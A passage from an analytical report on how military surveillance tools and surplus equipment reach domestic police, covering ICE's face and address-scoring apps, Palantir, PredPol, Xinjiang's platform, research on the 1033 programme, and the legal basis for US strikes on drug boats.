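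No public figure exists for how often the app is wrong in the field. Reporters found that it had misidentified one woman twice. An error rate of 1% would mean about 1,000 wrong results in 100,000 scans. The privacy group EPIC (2025) and its allies complained that ICE treats a match as a definitive finding of immigration status. A 2023 DHS policy barred using a match as the "sole basis" for enforcement. DHS took that policy off its website in February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*.

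So far little has slowed the app's spread. Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, described a plan to give a similar app to possibly more than a thousand local police agencies. Two weeks later, Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported that some agencies already had it. Chicago and Illinois have sued the department (Just Futures Law, *Mobile Fortify*, 2026), and House Homeland Security Committee Democrats have proposed a bill that would confine the app to ports of entry.

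A statute can stop the use of a surveillance tool quickly. In 2019 California passed a three-year ban on face recognition in officers' body cameras and other portable cameras, and the San Diego region switched off its system as the ban took effect. The ban has since expired.

### Palantir and the addresses with scores

Peter Thiel and several partners founded Palantir in 2003, with early funding from the CIA's investment fund. They adapted an idea from PayPal, which had used software to help analysts spot fraud. Responsible Statecraft's *Military contractors find big profits in war-to-homeland pipeline* reports that American forces tried Palantir's record-linking program, Gotham, in Iraq and Afghanistan to predict where enemies would use homemade bombs.

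The company was soon selling the software to the police. In New Orleans it provided the software free from 2012, and several city council members learned of this only when The Verge reported it in 2018. In Los Angeles a federal grant helped pay for a program called LASER, which used Palantir's software to compile lists of likely offenders. A person got five points for gang membership and one more for each recorded encounter with the police, so stopping someone because of their score would raise it further.

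ICE signed a $41 million contract with Palantir in 2014 and added another worth $30 million in 2025. One result is an app called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement). 404 Media reported in January 2026 that the app shows agents a map of possible deportation targets, with a file on each person and a score from 0 to 100 for how likely an address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department.

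These domestic uses rest on civilian law, not military law. Police generally don't need a warrant to analyse records they already hold. For the health data, the government cites the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952, which requires federal agencies to hand over information on where foreigners are.

ELITE's score estimates whether someone lives at a certain address, which is a narrower question than whether someone is a fighter, as Lavender's score estimated in Gaza. If ELITE's scores are accurate, agents who visit 50 addresses with a score of 80 will find about 10 out of date, and some of those homes will have new occupants. ICE has not published any test of the scores' accuracy.

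The department says a human always reviews the output before acting, which matters because federal policy requires impact assessments and a route of appeal only for AI that is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects that people cannot unsee a computer's suggestion. Stated that broadly, the objection would apply to any search engine, but it is much stronger when the agent has little other information. An ICE officer testified in an Oregon case that agents would choose an area where the map shows many people over a single house with a 10% score. In that case, the map determined which neighbourhood the agents visited, regardless of who made the final arrests.

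Several police forces have stopped using Palantir. New York's department cancelled its contract in 2017 and built its own system. New Orleans let its arrangement lapse after it drew publicity. Los Angeles ended LASER in 2019, after its inspector general found that about half of the people listed as chronic offenders had never been arrested for a gun crime. In 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the law that allowed police in the state of Hesse to use the company's software, because it let them analyse people's data on too little suspicion. Hesse rewrote the law and continued to use the software.

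Kimery (2026), in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*, reported in October that ICE was linking the databases of its branches and was using 12 AI applications.

### Predicting burglaries

In the late 2000s, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked on forecasting where crimes would cluster, with money from the Army Research Office and civilian science agencies. They borrowed mathematics that seismologists use to forecast aftershocks. Some of the researchers later applied the method to civilian deaths in Iraq.

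The idea is that a burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while, perhaps because the burglar comes back. For each square of the map, about 150 metres across, the model estimates the rate of crime on day *t*:

rate(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μ is the square's normal rate, and the sum runs over its past crimes, on days *tᵢ*. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary yesterday adds about 0.027 expected crimes today, and a burglary a month ago adds only 0.0015. The software ranks the squares and tells officers which ones to patrol.

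Two of the researchers helped found PredPol, a company that worked with the Los Angeles police and sold the software to other forces. Police needed no special legal authority to use it, because they may patrol any public street.

The best evidence for the software is a trial published in 2015. In three Los Angeles police divisions, the researchers chose at random each day whether officers got the software's map or a human analyst's. The software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as analysts did, a range that includes results from Kent in England. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the software's maps were associated with a 7.4% fall in crime, while the analysts' maps had no significant effect. But some of the researchers had a financial interest in the company. The city's inspector general reviewed the programme in 2019 and could not tell whether it had reduced crime.

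In 2023 The Markup, a news site, checked 23,631 crime predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Even a good forecast would usually miss, because most small squares on the map have no crime on a given shift. The predictions should therefore be compared with the squares an experienced officer would have picked. Still, police would understandably lose interest if nothing happened at 99 out of 100 predicted places.

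Critics also objected that the model learned from recorded crime, which depends partly on where police already patrol. Santa Cruz, one of the first cities to use PredPol, banned predictive policing in June 2020. Los Angeles had dropped the software two months earlier, and its police chief blamed the cost of the pandemic. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. Nobody had to prove the software unlawful, because cities that saw no benefit from it could stop paying for it.

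### Xinjiang

The most extreme case grew out of military technology but not a foreign war. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that makes radar and other military electronics, built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform for the police in Xinjiang, the home of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. Human Rights Watch traced the design to a military concept for combining sensors, communications and databases into one picture of a battlefield. China had not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so its engineers can't have learned to build the system by using it on foreigners.

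Chinese police may have learned from other countries' wars. The anthropologist Darren Byler has described how Chinese police scholars studied the counterinsurgency methods that American forces used in Iraq. If he is right, a country can bring wartime methods into its policing at home without having fought the war itself.

The authorities justified the platform under a 2015 counter-terrorism law and regional rules against "extremism". They cited attacks including a 2014 market bombing that killed dozens of people in Ürümqi, the regional capital.

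In 2019 Human Rights Watch and a German security company reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used to access the platform. It directed officers to investigate 36 types of people, including those who used too much electricity, avoided the front door or had little to do with their neighbours. According to a leaked government bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to camps for "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

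Most of the behaviour this system looked for was legal, so it makes little sense to ask for its error rate. A more reliable version would be worse, because it would find more people who had broken no law. In 2020, Human Rights Watch analysed a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, which suggested that the vast majority had done nothing unlawful.

No Chinese court or legislature stopped police from using the platform. The United States put trade restrictions on the region's police and several of their suppliers in 2019. At the end of that year, Chinese officials announced that everyone in the training centres had "graduated", but the government has not let independent investigators check how police use the platform now.

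### Tools that never arrived

These cases are famous because something happened. Other tools stalled at the point where someone had to ask permission to use them at home.

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency began a project called Total Information Awareness to find terrorists by searching through records of travel, purchases and much else. Congress ended its funding the next year after a public outcry. But it let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence and, at least on paper, barred agencies from using them on Americans.

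In 2007 DHS planned an office that would give domestic agencies, including police, more access to spy satellite images. Members of Congress withheld funds because they wanted answers about privacy and the limits on military help for police. The department dropped the plan in 2009, after police chiefs told it that satellite images were not a priority.

Some transfers have been partial. CBP flies the same model of Reaper drone that the Air Force uses for strikes, but CBP's drones carry no missiles. There is no public evidence that any police force uses software like Lavender to choose whom to shoot.

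Nobody can calculate from these examples what share of military surveillance tools come into domestic use, because nobody has a full list of the tools armies have used. The failures do suggest that the gap between foreign and domestic rules can block a transfer. An intelligence agency needs legal authority to turn its own satellite on its own country, while a retired officer selling cameras to a city doesn't face that obstacle.

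### What carried the tools home

Coyne and Hall's channels fit parts of the record well, but at least four other explanations compete with them.

Surveillance tools have become cheaper. Soldiers in Iraq carried special devices to scan faces and eyes, but an ICE agent needs only a phone. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the reporter Sam Biddle says that anyone can now buy abilities that used to belong to spy agencies. Police would probably have acquired cheap face recognition even if no army had used it, as shops and airports did.

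Companies also look for more customers, whether or not the rules abroad are looser. Responsible Statecraft reports that over 1,000 American law enforcement and security agencies use drones from Skydio, whose aircraft have flown in Gaza and Ukraine. The company recruited police officers to test its drones, recommend them to other departments and appear in its advertising.

Federal grants lower the price further, and they helped pay for San Diego's face recognition and for LASER in Los Angeles. This explanation partly overlaps with the boomerang explanation, because Congress greatly expanded such grants after the attacks of September 2001. The war on terror may have brought tools home through grants that helped police buy them, just as a separate scheme gives police surplus army equipment.

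Many tools considered military began as civilian technology. Skydio first sold its drones to hobbyists. Defense Media Network reports that even Angel Fire's wide-angle sensor came from commercial imaging technology. Use in war developed such tools further and gave them good publicity.

| Case | Used in a foreign war first? | Main push towards police use | Did police depend on looser wartime or foreign rules? |
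|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore's cameras | Yes | A retired officer's company and a philanthropy | No |
| Mobile Fortify | Partly; soldiers used similar methods | The border agency and cheap phones | No, but it depends on border rules |
| Palantir | Yes | Sales, free trials and federal grants | No |
| Crime prediction | No, only army-funded research | Academics who founded a company | No |
| Xinjiang's platform | No | A state military contractor | No |

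These five cases partly support the claim that tools used in war come home. Two of the tools had clearly been used in a foreign war before the police got them, and a third borrowed from wartime practice. The cases give much less support to the claim about law, because in none of them did the police need the gap between the rules for war and the rules for policing. Mobile Fortify comes closest, but its use exploits the gap between the rules for airports and the rules for streets.

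The looser rules abroad may still have helped engineers in the early development of these tools. People in Fallujah could not ask an American judge to ground Angel Fire, and Iraqis at a checkpoint could hardly refuse an eye scan. Engineers got years of practice that would have been hard to get in Ohio. That advantage is hard to measure, but it is the part of Coyne and Hall's theory that these cases support best.

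Five cases are too few to rule out a role for legal gaps elsewhere, and they omit surveillance where the gap clearly matters, such as the FBI's searches for Americans in data collected under Section 702. Those searches put information the government already holds to domestic use. Equipment and software, by contrast, can reach police through an ordinary purchase, and in the American cases weak domestic rules let police use them, so a law that made armies follow police rules abroad would not have kept the planes out of Baltimore.

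## Whether military equipment makes policing better or worse

Many police chiefs believe that equipment brought home from war helps police protect people, and if so, it does no harm. An armoured vehicle lets officers reach a wounded person within range of a gunman, and an army truck with high wheels can get through a flooded street after a hurricane. Taxpayers have already paid for the equipment, which would often be scrapped otherwise.

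Police can also send a robot into a building ahead of an officer. In March 2024, Massachusetts state police sent a robot dog into a house where an armed man had barricaded himself, and he shot it three times. Police later arrested him. If an officer had gone in first, the officer or the man might have died.

### Drones that arrive first

In 2018, police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls. An operator launches a drone from a rooftop when a call comes in, and officers watch the video on their phones while they drive to the scene. One caller reported a man waving a gun outside a taco shop. The drone's camera showed that he was holding a cigarette lighter, so the officers knew before they arrived that he was probably unarmed.

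By the department's own count, drones have reached most of these calls before any officer. For roughly a fifth to a quarter of the calls, the department didn't need to send a patrol car. These figures are good evidence that drones save time, but not that they prevent shootings or wrongful arrests. Testing that would require comparing calls that got a drone with similar calls that did not.

In 2024 WIRED examined records of nearly 10,000 police drone flights in Chula Vista. Roughly one in ten had no stated purpose, and the drones spent more time over poorer neighbourhoods. The difference may only reflect where people call the police, but the cameras also film residents who did not call. Chula Vista's early drones were civilian models from the Chinese company DJI, so its experience is better evidence for police drones in general than for military surplus.

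### How the 1033 programme works

American police get surplus military equipment mainly through the 1033 programme, named after a section of the 1997 defence act. A local official quoted in Good Authority's *The Trump administration said that militarizing the police reduces crime* (2020) called it "Uncle Sam's Goodwill Store", after the American chain of charity shops. Congress first allowed transfers of surplus equipment to police in 1990, mostly for the war on drugs, and later added terrorism, disasters and border security as permitted purposes. A police force applies through a state coordinator, explains what it wants and why, and pays for shipping if the Pentagon agrees.

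According to the Defense Logistics Agency's *LESO Public Information*, police have received equipment that originally cost the military over $8.4 billion, and more than 8,800 agencies have enrolled. Small arms make up less than 2% of the items and tactical vehicles less than 1%. Counting items understates the importance of the vehicles, because one armoured truck costs as much as thousands of pairs of gloves. Police eventually own ordinary goods such as clothing, which the Defense Logistics Agency then deletes from its database. "Controlled" items such as rifles still belong to the Pentagon, and police must return them when they no longer need them.

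The programme is smaller than it was in 2014. Bove and Gavrilova (2017), in *Police officer on the frontline or a soldier?*, put its yearly value at under $30 million in 2006 and $750 million in 2014. The Defense Logistics Agency's public page puts it at $164 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Another agency document gives just over $123 million, across some 461 police agencies, or about one in nineteen of those enrolled.

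RAND's *An Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Excess Property Program* counted over 7,000 types of item, from hand warmers to rifles. Nearly two-thirds of the mine-resistant vehicles went to forces with fewer than 100 officers. Between 2014 and 2016 the programme suspended agencies 268 times and expelled 24, most often for missing weapons or failing to follow the rules. Checks on applicants were also weak. In 2017 congressional auditors invented a police agency and obtained controlled items worth $1.2 million for it, according to the Progressive Caucus Center, a policy group allied with left-wing Democrats.

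Police can also buy new equipment through federal contracts under the less familiar 1122 programme. Women for Weapons Trade Transparency's *The 1122 Program An Investigative Analysis* (2024) traced more than $42 million of these purchases through public records requests. Inkstick's *The hidden militarization of the United States* reports that the General Services Administration, which helps run the programme, denied collecting data on transfers.

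### The studies that found less crime

A police force that faces more crime may ask for more equipment, so simply comparing well-equipped and poorly equipped places would be misleading. Bove and Gavrilova therefore used changes in US military spending, which affected transfers but had nothing to do with local crime. When the Pentagon spent more, for example because fighting in Afghanistan had intensified, it had more surplus equipment to give away the next year. The researchers compared counties that often took surplus with counties that seldom did, in the years after high and low military spending. Their data covered more than 176,000 transfers between 2006 and 2012.

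They estimated that 10% more equipment led to 5.9 fewer crimes a year per 100,000 people, a fall of about 0.24%. For the average county, the extra equipment was worth about $5,800, and the crimes it prevented would have cost society about $112,000, assuming a population of 100,000. In a county of 25,000, the benefit would be about $28,000, still nearly five times the cost.

This is a surprisingly large effect for second-hand equipment. The equipment had no meaningful effect on arrests, so Bove and Gavrilova concluded that the sight of it deterred criminals. But the largest effect came from a miscellaneous category that included office supplies, furniture and plumbing parts. The researchers suggested that better-equipped offices might free officers to go on patrol. That is possible for computers, but desks seem unlikely to prevent more crime than armoured trucks. The result suggests that something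 other than the equipment was affecting the figures.

Harris, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Peacekeeping Force*, focused on tactical weapons, optics and vehicles. They relied on changes in what the Pentagon had available and in what it cost police to obtain it. More equipment led to fewer assaults on officers, fewer complaints from citizens and more drug arrests, with no increase in deaths of suspects. Bove and Gavrilova wrote that the study also found larger falls in robbery, assault and vehicle theft than their own had. Harris and colleagues acknowledged, though, that people might be too intimidated to complain. A summary of their work, *Study finds tactical gear does not cause police to be more aggressive* (2017), also called for more oversight.

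Attorney General Jeff Sessions cited these findings in August 2017, when the Trump administration lifted limits on the programme. He said studies had shown the equipment "reduces crime rates".

### The study that found more killings

Delehanty, Mewhirter and colleagues (2017), in *Militarization and police violence*, asked whether military equipment makes police more violent. They argued that it brings military training and a military outlook, which lead officers to rely on force. They compared the value of each county's surplus military equipment with the number of people its police killed the following year, controlling for population, income, violent crime and drug use. Good records of killings were available for only four states (Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire), which left 390 observations, each covering one county in one year.

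A county that received nothing could expect 0.287 killings a year, compared with 0.656 for one that received the maximum. That is an increase of about 129%, but only between the two extremes. The model uses the logarithm of the equipment's value, so the first few dollars have the most effect. If the researchers handled counties with no equipment in the usual way, by adding one dollar before taking the logarithm, then $1,000 worth of surplus would multiply expected killings by:

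e^(0.055 × ln 1,001) ≈ 1.46

Receiving a few old desks is very unlikely to make police kill 46% more people. More likely, the counties that took surplus already differed from those that did not.

Because police who expected violence might order more equipment, the researchers also counted dogs killed by police, since forces do not request armoured vehicles to deal with dogs. Expected dog killings rose from 0.009 to 0.161 a year between the same extremes. This check is useful but incomplete, because a force that plans more drug raids will want more equipment and will also meet more dogs. Delehanty and colleagues called their analysis "relatively preliminary" and could not separate lawful killings from unlawful ones.

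In a working paper, the economist Gbenga Ajilore reached a partly opposite result, finding that acquiring military vehicles led to fewer incidents of force, although departments with SWAT teams had more.

### SWAT teams

SWAT ("special weapons and tactics") teams often have advanced combat training and a command structure modelled on military special forces. Mummolo (2018), in *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime*, studied these teams because he thought the records of surplus equipment were incomplete.

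A Maryland law that has since expired required every police agency to record what its SWAT teams did. Police deployed the teams about 8,200 times in five years. 91% of deployments were to serve a search warrant, and fewer than 5% involved a barricaded person. The teams forced their way in 68% of the time. Violence was rarer than their critics might expect, with shots fired in 1.2% of deployments and someone killed in 0.11%, or about nine.

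Police deployed SWAT teams more often in places with more Black residents. Across three large agencies, a 10% increase in the Black share of a postcode's population was associated with about 10.9% more deployments per resident, even after Mummolo controlled for crime and income. He cautioned that this doesn't prove race was the cause.

He also compared each of about 9,000 agencies across the country with itself in 2000, 2004 and 2008. Violent crime rose by 6.5% in agencies that gained a SWAT team. When he allowed each agency its own trend, the estimate fell to 4.3%, which could easily have been due to chance. He found no sign that having a team made officers safer. In Maryland, a 10% increase in SWAT deployments changed crime and assaults on officers by less than 1%. Some versions of the Maryland analysis showed small declines in assaults, so a modest benefit remains possible.

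To measure public trust, Mummolo showed people a news article about a police chief who wanted a bigger budget. Everyone read the same text, but the photograph varied at random, from officers in ordinary uniform to officers with rifles and an armoured vehicle. In the larger survey, of 4,465 people, the armoured vehicle picture raised people's ratings of crime in the city by 2.2 points on a 100-point scale and lowered their support for more patrols in their own neighbourhood by 3.2 points. These effects are small, but each person saw only one photograph, and only briefly.

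### How bad records create a false effect

In December 2020, *Nature Human Behaviour* published two papers that undermined most of the earlier research on the 1033 programme. One was by Anna Gunderson and colleagues at Emory University, and the other was by Kenneth Lowande of the University of Michigan. By the time the papers appeared in print in 2021, little evidence remained that surplus equipment reduces crime.

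Most researchers had used a list that the government released in 2014 to work out what each force had owned in earlier years. But the list recorded only what police held in 2014, so it left out anything they had already returned, destroyed or passed to another force. Lowande and Ayse Eldes explained the problem in Good Authority, which reported that seven of the fourteen papers written on the programme between 2015 and 2019 cited news organisations' copies of these records.

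Suppose four towns each receive an armoured truck in 2008, and the trucks have no effect on crime. Crime falls in two towns and rises in the other two for unrelated reasons. In the towns where it rises, new police chiefs take over and send the trucks back.

| Town | Crimes in 2008 | Crimes in 2013 | Had a truck from 2008 | Truck on the 2014 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
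| Birch | 100 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar | 100 | 120 | Yes | No, returned in 2013 |
| Dale | 100 | 120 | Yes | No, returned in 2013 |

A researcher who has only the 2014 list will think Cedar and Dale never had trucks. Crime fell by 20% in the towns that seem to have had trucks and rose by 20% in the others, so the trucks appear to work very well. If Alder and Birch had instead returned their trucks because crime had fallen, the same kind of list would make trucks appear to cause crime. Bad records can therefore create a false benefit or a false harm, and more sophisticated statistics don't solve the problem if nobody recorded the returns.

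The 2014 data also grouped equipment by county, although individual police forces receive it. If a city's crimes fall from 1,000 to 900 while a nearby suburb gets a truck and stays at 100, crime in the county falls by 9% and the truck appears to be the cause. Emory University's *Militarizing police does not reduce crime, new Emory data analysis finds* (2020) describes how Gunderson and colleagues tested for this by repeating the two 2017 studies. With the old data, they got the original results. With newer records for individual agencies, which police had to keep more carefully after 2015, they no longer found that the equipment reduced crime.

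### When the equipment went back

Lowande checked 3.8 million archived inventory records. More than 15,000 controlled items disappeared from police inventories in a typical three-month period, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020). About one weapon in five was gone within five years. According to the same article, the faults in the data also affect studies that found more police violence, which would include the one by Delehanty and colleagues.

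Lowande then studied a recall, ordered by President Barack Obama in 2015, that made several hundred police departments give up certain equipment while similar departments kept theirs. Mummolo, in *Re-evaluating police militarization*, considers this a credible test because some places escaped the recall for arbitrary reasons probably unrelated to crime. Lowande found essentially no difference afterwards in violent crime or officer safety.

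The recall was a narrow test, though. The Defense Logistics Agency counted 126 tracked armoured vehicles, 138 grenade launchers and 1,623 bayonets, so 86% of the recalled items were bayonets. Losing those was unlikely to change the murder rate. Police kept their rifles and wheeled armoured vehicles, so the recall provides little evidence about the effects of that equipment.

The strongest later experiment tested soldiers rather than their equipment. Blair and Weintraub (2023), in *Little evidence that military policing reduces crime or improves human security*, studied army patrols of randomly chosen blocks in high-crime areas of Cali, Colombia. An earlier version, *Military Policing Exacerbates Crime and Human Rights Abuses*, reported weak effects at best while the patrols continued and more crime in the weeks after they ended. It also found some signs of more human rights abuses, apparently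 committed mostly by police. Cali is very different from a Kansas county, but random assignment removes most of the problems that spoiled the American studies.

Researchers still know little about the effects of the 1033 programme itself. *1033 Program data for studying Policing and militarization* presents a public database that its creators rebuilt because bad data had obscured those effects. The failure to find a benefit doesn't prove harm, but police departments and politicians who justify military equipment by pointing to lower crime no longer have good evidence for that claim.

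### Limits since 2015

American presidents have changed the rules on transfers repeatedly, and Congress has done so less often. The dates below come mainly from the Defense Logistics Agency's account.

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Obama's order | Led to bans on tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers, bayonets and some other items |
| November 2015 | Act of Congress | Required local civilian approval and training rules for controlled items |
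| August 2017 | Trump's order | Revoked Obama's order and allowed tracked vehicles and bayonets again |
| January 2021 | Act of Congress | Banned bayonets, most grenades, armed tracked vehicles and armed drones; required training in calming confrontations |
| May 2022 | Biden's order | Banned silencers and limited armoured vehicles to uses such as hostage rescue and disasters |
| January 2025 | Trump's order | Revoked Biden's order |
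| April 2025 | Trump's order | Told officials to increase the supply of surplus to police within 90 days |

Obama's and Biden's orders each lasted less than three years, but the changes Congress made are still in force. So a police force cannot get an armed drone through the 1033 programme in 2026, whatever the president wants. The orders also changed less than people arguing over them suggested, because the Pentagon already refused to transfer most of the items they banned. It had stopped issuing grenade launchers in 1999, and Biden's ban on silencers led to the return of 240 of them.

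The April 2025 order went beyond surplus equipment and told the defence secretary to work out how military "assets, training, non-lethal capabilities, and personnel" could help prevent crime. Wimbish (July 2026) reported in *Feds and Deputized Cops Stockpiling War Machines for Deportation* that immigration agents and the local police who work with them were amassing record amounts of military-grade weapons. ICE had also hired 12,000 people quickly. Lowande told Wimbish he worried about giving such weapons to recruits with less training than ordinary police.

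Wimbish drew on procurement records as well as Pentagon property data, so tighter rules on surplus would not affect all of these weapons. The Policing Project's *Police Militarization*, a joint report with researchers at Emory and the National Police Foundation, concluded that ending the 1033 programme would not stop police militarisation and recommended stronger democratic control over the police instead.

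### What carries over to AI

The law behind the 1033 programme covers property that the military no longer needs. An army can give police a copy of its software and keep its own, so the supply does not depend on what the military has left over. A limit on surplus property would therefore miss most AI. Bove and Gavrilova's method would not work for software, because it relied on the Pentagon having more to give away in some years than in others.

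Software can also be harder to take back than equipment. The Pentagon could count 1,623 bayonets as they arrived, but a police force that returns a program might keep a copy or the lists of suspects it produced. But if the program runs on a company's servers, the company can cut off every user within minutes, far faster than armoured vehicles could be collected from several hundred towns.

People notice an armoured vehicle on their street, and Mummolo's study using photographs suggests that this makes some of them less willing to pay for the police. They can't react this way to software they don't know about, as was the case with Palantir's software in New Orleans. Military equipment was also supposed to deter crime by being visible, and a secret program could not deter crime that way.

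Most studies of military equipment measured crimes, assaults and deaths, partly because police and hospitals record them. AI surveillance might change whom police watch, stop or question without changing any of these numbers. To study its effects, researchers would need to count searches of innocent people and mistaken stops, which police forces have less reason to record.

The benefits could be larger too. Chalfin, Ridgeway and colleagues studied three police districts in Philadelphia, where officers received 435 smartphones in 2021 and new centres began to analyse and share information. In a comparison with six districts that got no phones, the share of violent crimes that police cleared rose from 24% to 30%. This is better evidence of a benefit than anyone has found for surplus weapons. But the phones and the centres arrived together, so the study cannot show which helped. Police usually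 count a case as cleared when they arrest someone, even if a court later acquits that person.

The usual argument for having a SWAT team is that police need one for gunmen and hostage situations, but in Maryland nine in ten deployments were for search warrants. A city that buys a face recognition program to find kidnapped children may likewise use it mostly on shoplifters, so the city should judge the program mainly by how well it works on shoplifters.

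The 1033 programme's records were so poor that researchers lost track of rifles that had serial numbers. Searches with AI software could be even harder to track, because they leave no trace unless the software keeps a log. Police forces could require a log that shows who ran each search, why, and what happened to the person they found. They could also introduce the software in randomly chosen districts first, and count both the mistaken stops it led to and the crimes it helped solve.

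## Who decides whether the rules of war or of policing apply

The strict rules on policing protect people only if the government accepts that it is doing police work. A government that says it is at war claims the right to kill people for belonging to an enemy group. If a government says a protest group has foreign ties, it can use intelligence powers that it could not use on a purely domestic group. The law has tests for telling these situations apart, but officials apply them first, often in secret, and judges may never get to check their decisions.

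### The test for an armed conflict

Most international lawyers decide whether an armed conflict exists using a test from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against Muslims and Croats in 1992. Tadić argued that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had no authority to try him. In 1995 its appeals judges held that an armed conflict exists when states use force against each other, or when there is "protracted armed violence" between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. Lawyers call a conflict that isn't between states a non-international armed conflict.

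Such a conflict requires both organisation and intensity. Just Security's *Operation Southern Spear* lists the signs that the tribunal's judges looked for in later cases. Signs of organisation include commands that the group's members obey and the ability to plan military operations, get weapons and recruits, and negotiate a ceasefire as a single party. Signs of intensity include repeated clashes over a wide area, heavy weapons, many casualties, large troop deployments and civilians fleeing. No single sign is essential, and there is no minimum number of deaths. Banditry and isolated terrorist attacks do not qualify.

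Whether the rules of war or of policing apply depends on the fighting, not on what the government calls it. As Lawfare puts it, the existence of a war is a factual matter, and a president cannot simply declare one. Some cases are borderline. In 1997 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights treated a 30-hour battle at an Argentine barracks as an armed conflict, although few people would call 30 hours protracted.

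### The "preposterous" remark

The judges in *Tadić* also called it "preposterous" that a government should be allowed to use weapons on its own rebels that it may not use on another state's army. They reasoned that what is inhumane in a war between states is just as inhumane in a civil war. One of their examples was Iraq's gassing of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988.

The judges were interpreting the law of armed conflict, which does not apply to a riot, so their remark does not mean that police should avoid using tear gas on rioters. The ICRC's *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* quotes the remark with approval and leaves police use of tear gas and expanding bullets to separate commentaries. Police also have to meet a stricter test before they use force at all, which is a practical reason not to extend the remark to them.

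That reason does not hold for every ban. If states banned a weapon because it was cruel, or because no machine should choose whom to kill, the tribunal's reasoning would also apply to the police, even though its ruling would not.

In *Differences in the Law of Weaponry When Applied to Non-International Armed Conflicts*, Boothby, a British air force officer, finds it illogical for police and soldiers to have different rules on expanding bullets. The ICRC often argues that civil and international wars should have the same weapons rules because soldiers carry the same weapons in both, and Boothby replies that police in many countries carry those weapons too. He wants soldiers to be able to use expanding bullets against a hostage-taker or suicide bomber, and he thinks it inconceivable that troops in such an emergency would stop to debate whether an armed conflict exists. Somebody has to settle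 that question before launching an autonomous weapon, because its software already contains the rules for choosing targets.

### Drug boats

On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed all 11 people aboard. Two survived the first strike, and a second strike killed them in the wreckage. President Trump said the boat carried members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. For decades the US Coast Guard had stopped boats like this and arrested the crews.

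The military had announced 63 such attacks by 14 July 2026, and they had killed 221 people, according to *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), a report for the Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group. The attacks have continued. One on 30 November killed six people, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026). Another on 5 December killed two. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) puts the death toll at 248 or more.

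The government's legal theory is in a Justice Department memo dated three days after the first attack. The memo is still secret, but journalists and members of Congress have described much of it. Its central claim is that the United States is in a non-international armed conflict with 24 groups, whose names are also secret. CNN reported that the Defense Department told Congress the smugglers are "unlawful combatants". Under this theory, the cartels sell drugs to pay for violence against Americans and allied governments. The theory treats the cocaine as a lawful military target because it earns money for the enemy, according to The Intercept (2025), and treats a dead crew member as an enemy casualty or collateral damage.

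The department's lawyers also concluded that the attacks are not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires Congress to approve hostilities within 60 days. Their reasons included the limited scale of the attacks and the lack of danger to American personnel. Critics find it absurd to claim that the country is at war but not engaged in hostilities. The two terms come from different laws, and Barack Obama's lawyers made a similar argument about the bombing of Libya in 2011. But the combination is convenient for the president, who can use lethal force under the rules of war without a vote in Congress.

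The theory has some basis. Drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and since 2001 the United States has treated al-Qaeda, which is also not a state, as an enemy in an armed conflict. Just Security accepts that Colombia's ELN guerrillas and Mexico's Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels are arguably organised enough to be parties to such a conflict.

The cartels have been fighting Colombia and Mexico, but only the United States has used military force in its supposed conflict with them. If one-sided force were enough, a government could create the war it needed just by killing more people. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt, quoted in PBS's *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike*, observes that Colombia was at war with the FARC rebels because they attacked the government, not because they sold drugs. Even two lawyers who supported a broad reading of self-defence after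 2001 wrote in War on the Rocks that a threat has to overwhelm ordinary law enforcement before it becomes an armed conflict. The Coast Guard is plainly not overwhelmed. It still boards boats in the eastern Pacific and has seized over 100 tonnes of cocaine there since August 2025.

Even in a real war, the crews would not be lawful targets. Experts convened by the ICRC agreed that a civilian who drives ammunition from a factory to a port is not taking a direct part in hostilities. An attacker may hit the truck but has to count the driver's probable death as civilian harm. A man carrying cocaine for sale is further from any fighting than that driver. In a separate memo on the capture of Venezuela's president, which the government did release, the Justice Department's lawyers treated "war-sustaining activities" as direct participation. Just Security points out that they cited nothing to support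 this. Taken literally, their position could make civilians who work in an enemy's oil industry lawful targets. The Pentagon, however, concluded in the 2010s that the drivers of Islamic State's oil trucks were civilians.

The critics have much the better of this argument.

### What the war label does for AI

Software can find a smuggler's boat under the rules of war or of policing, but the consequences of a mistake are very different. Over 13 months in 2024 and 2025, about one in five boats that the Coast Guard stopped on suspicion of smuggling had no contraband, and everyone went home. If the military's intelligence were no better, about 13 of the 67 boats it had hit by mid-July 2026 would have had no contraband. Nobody outside the government can check this. Senator Tim Kaine said in June that the military uses three secret criteria to select boats, and that evidence of drugs aboard is not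 one of them.

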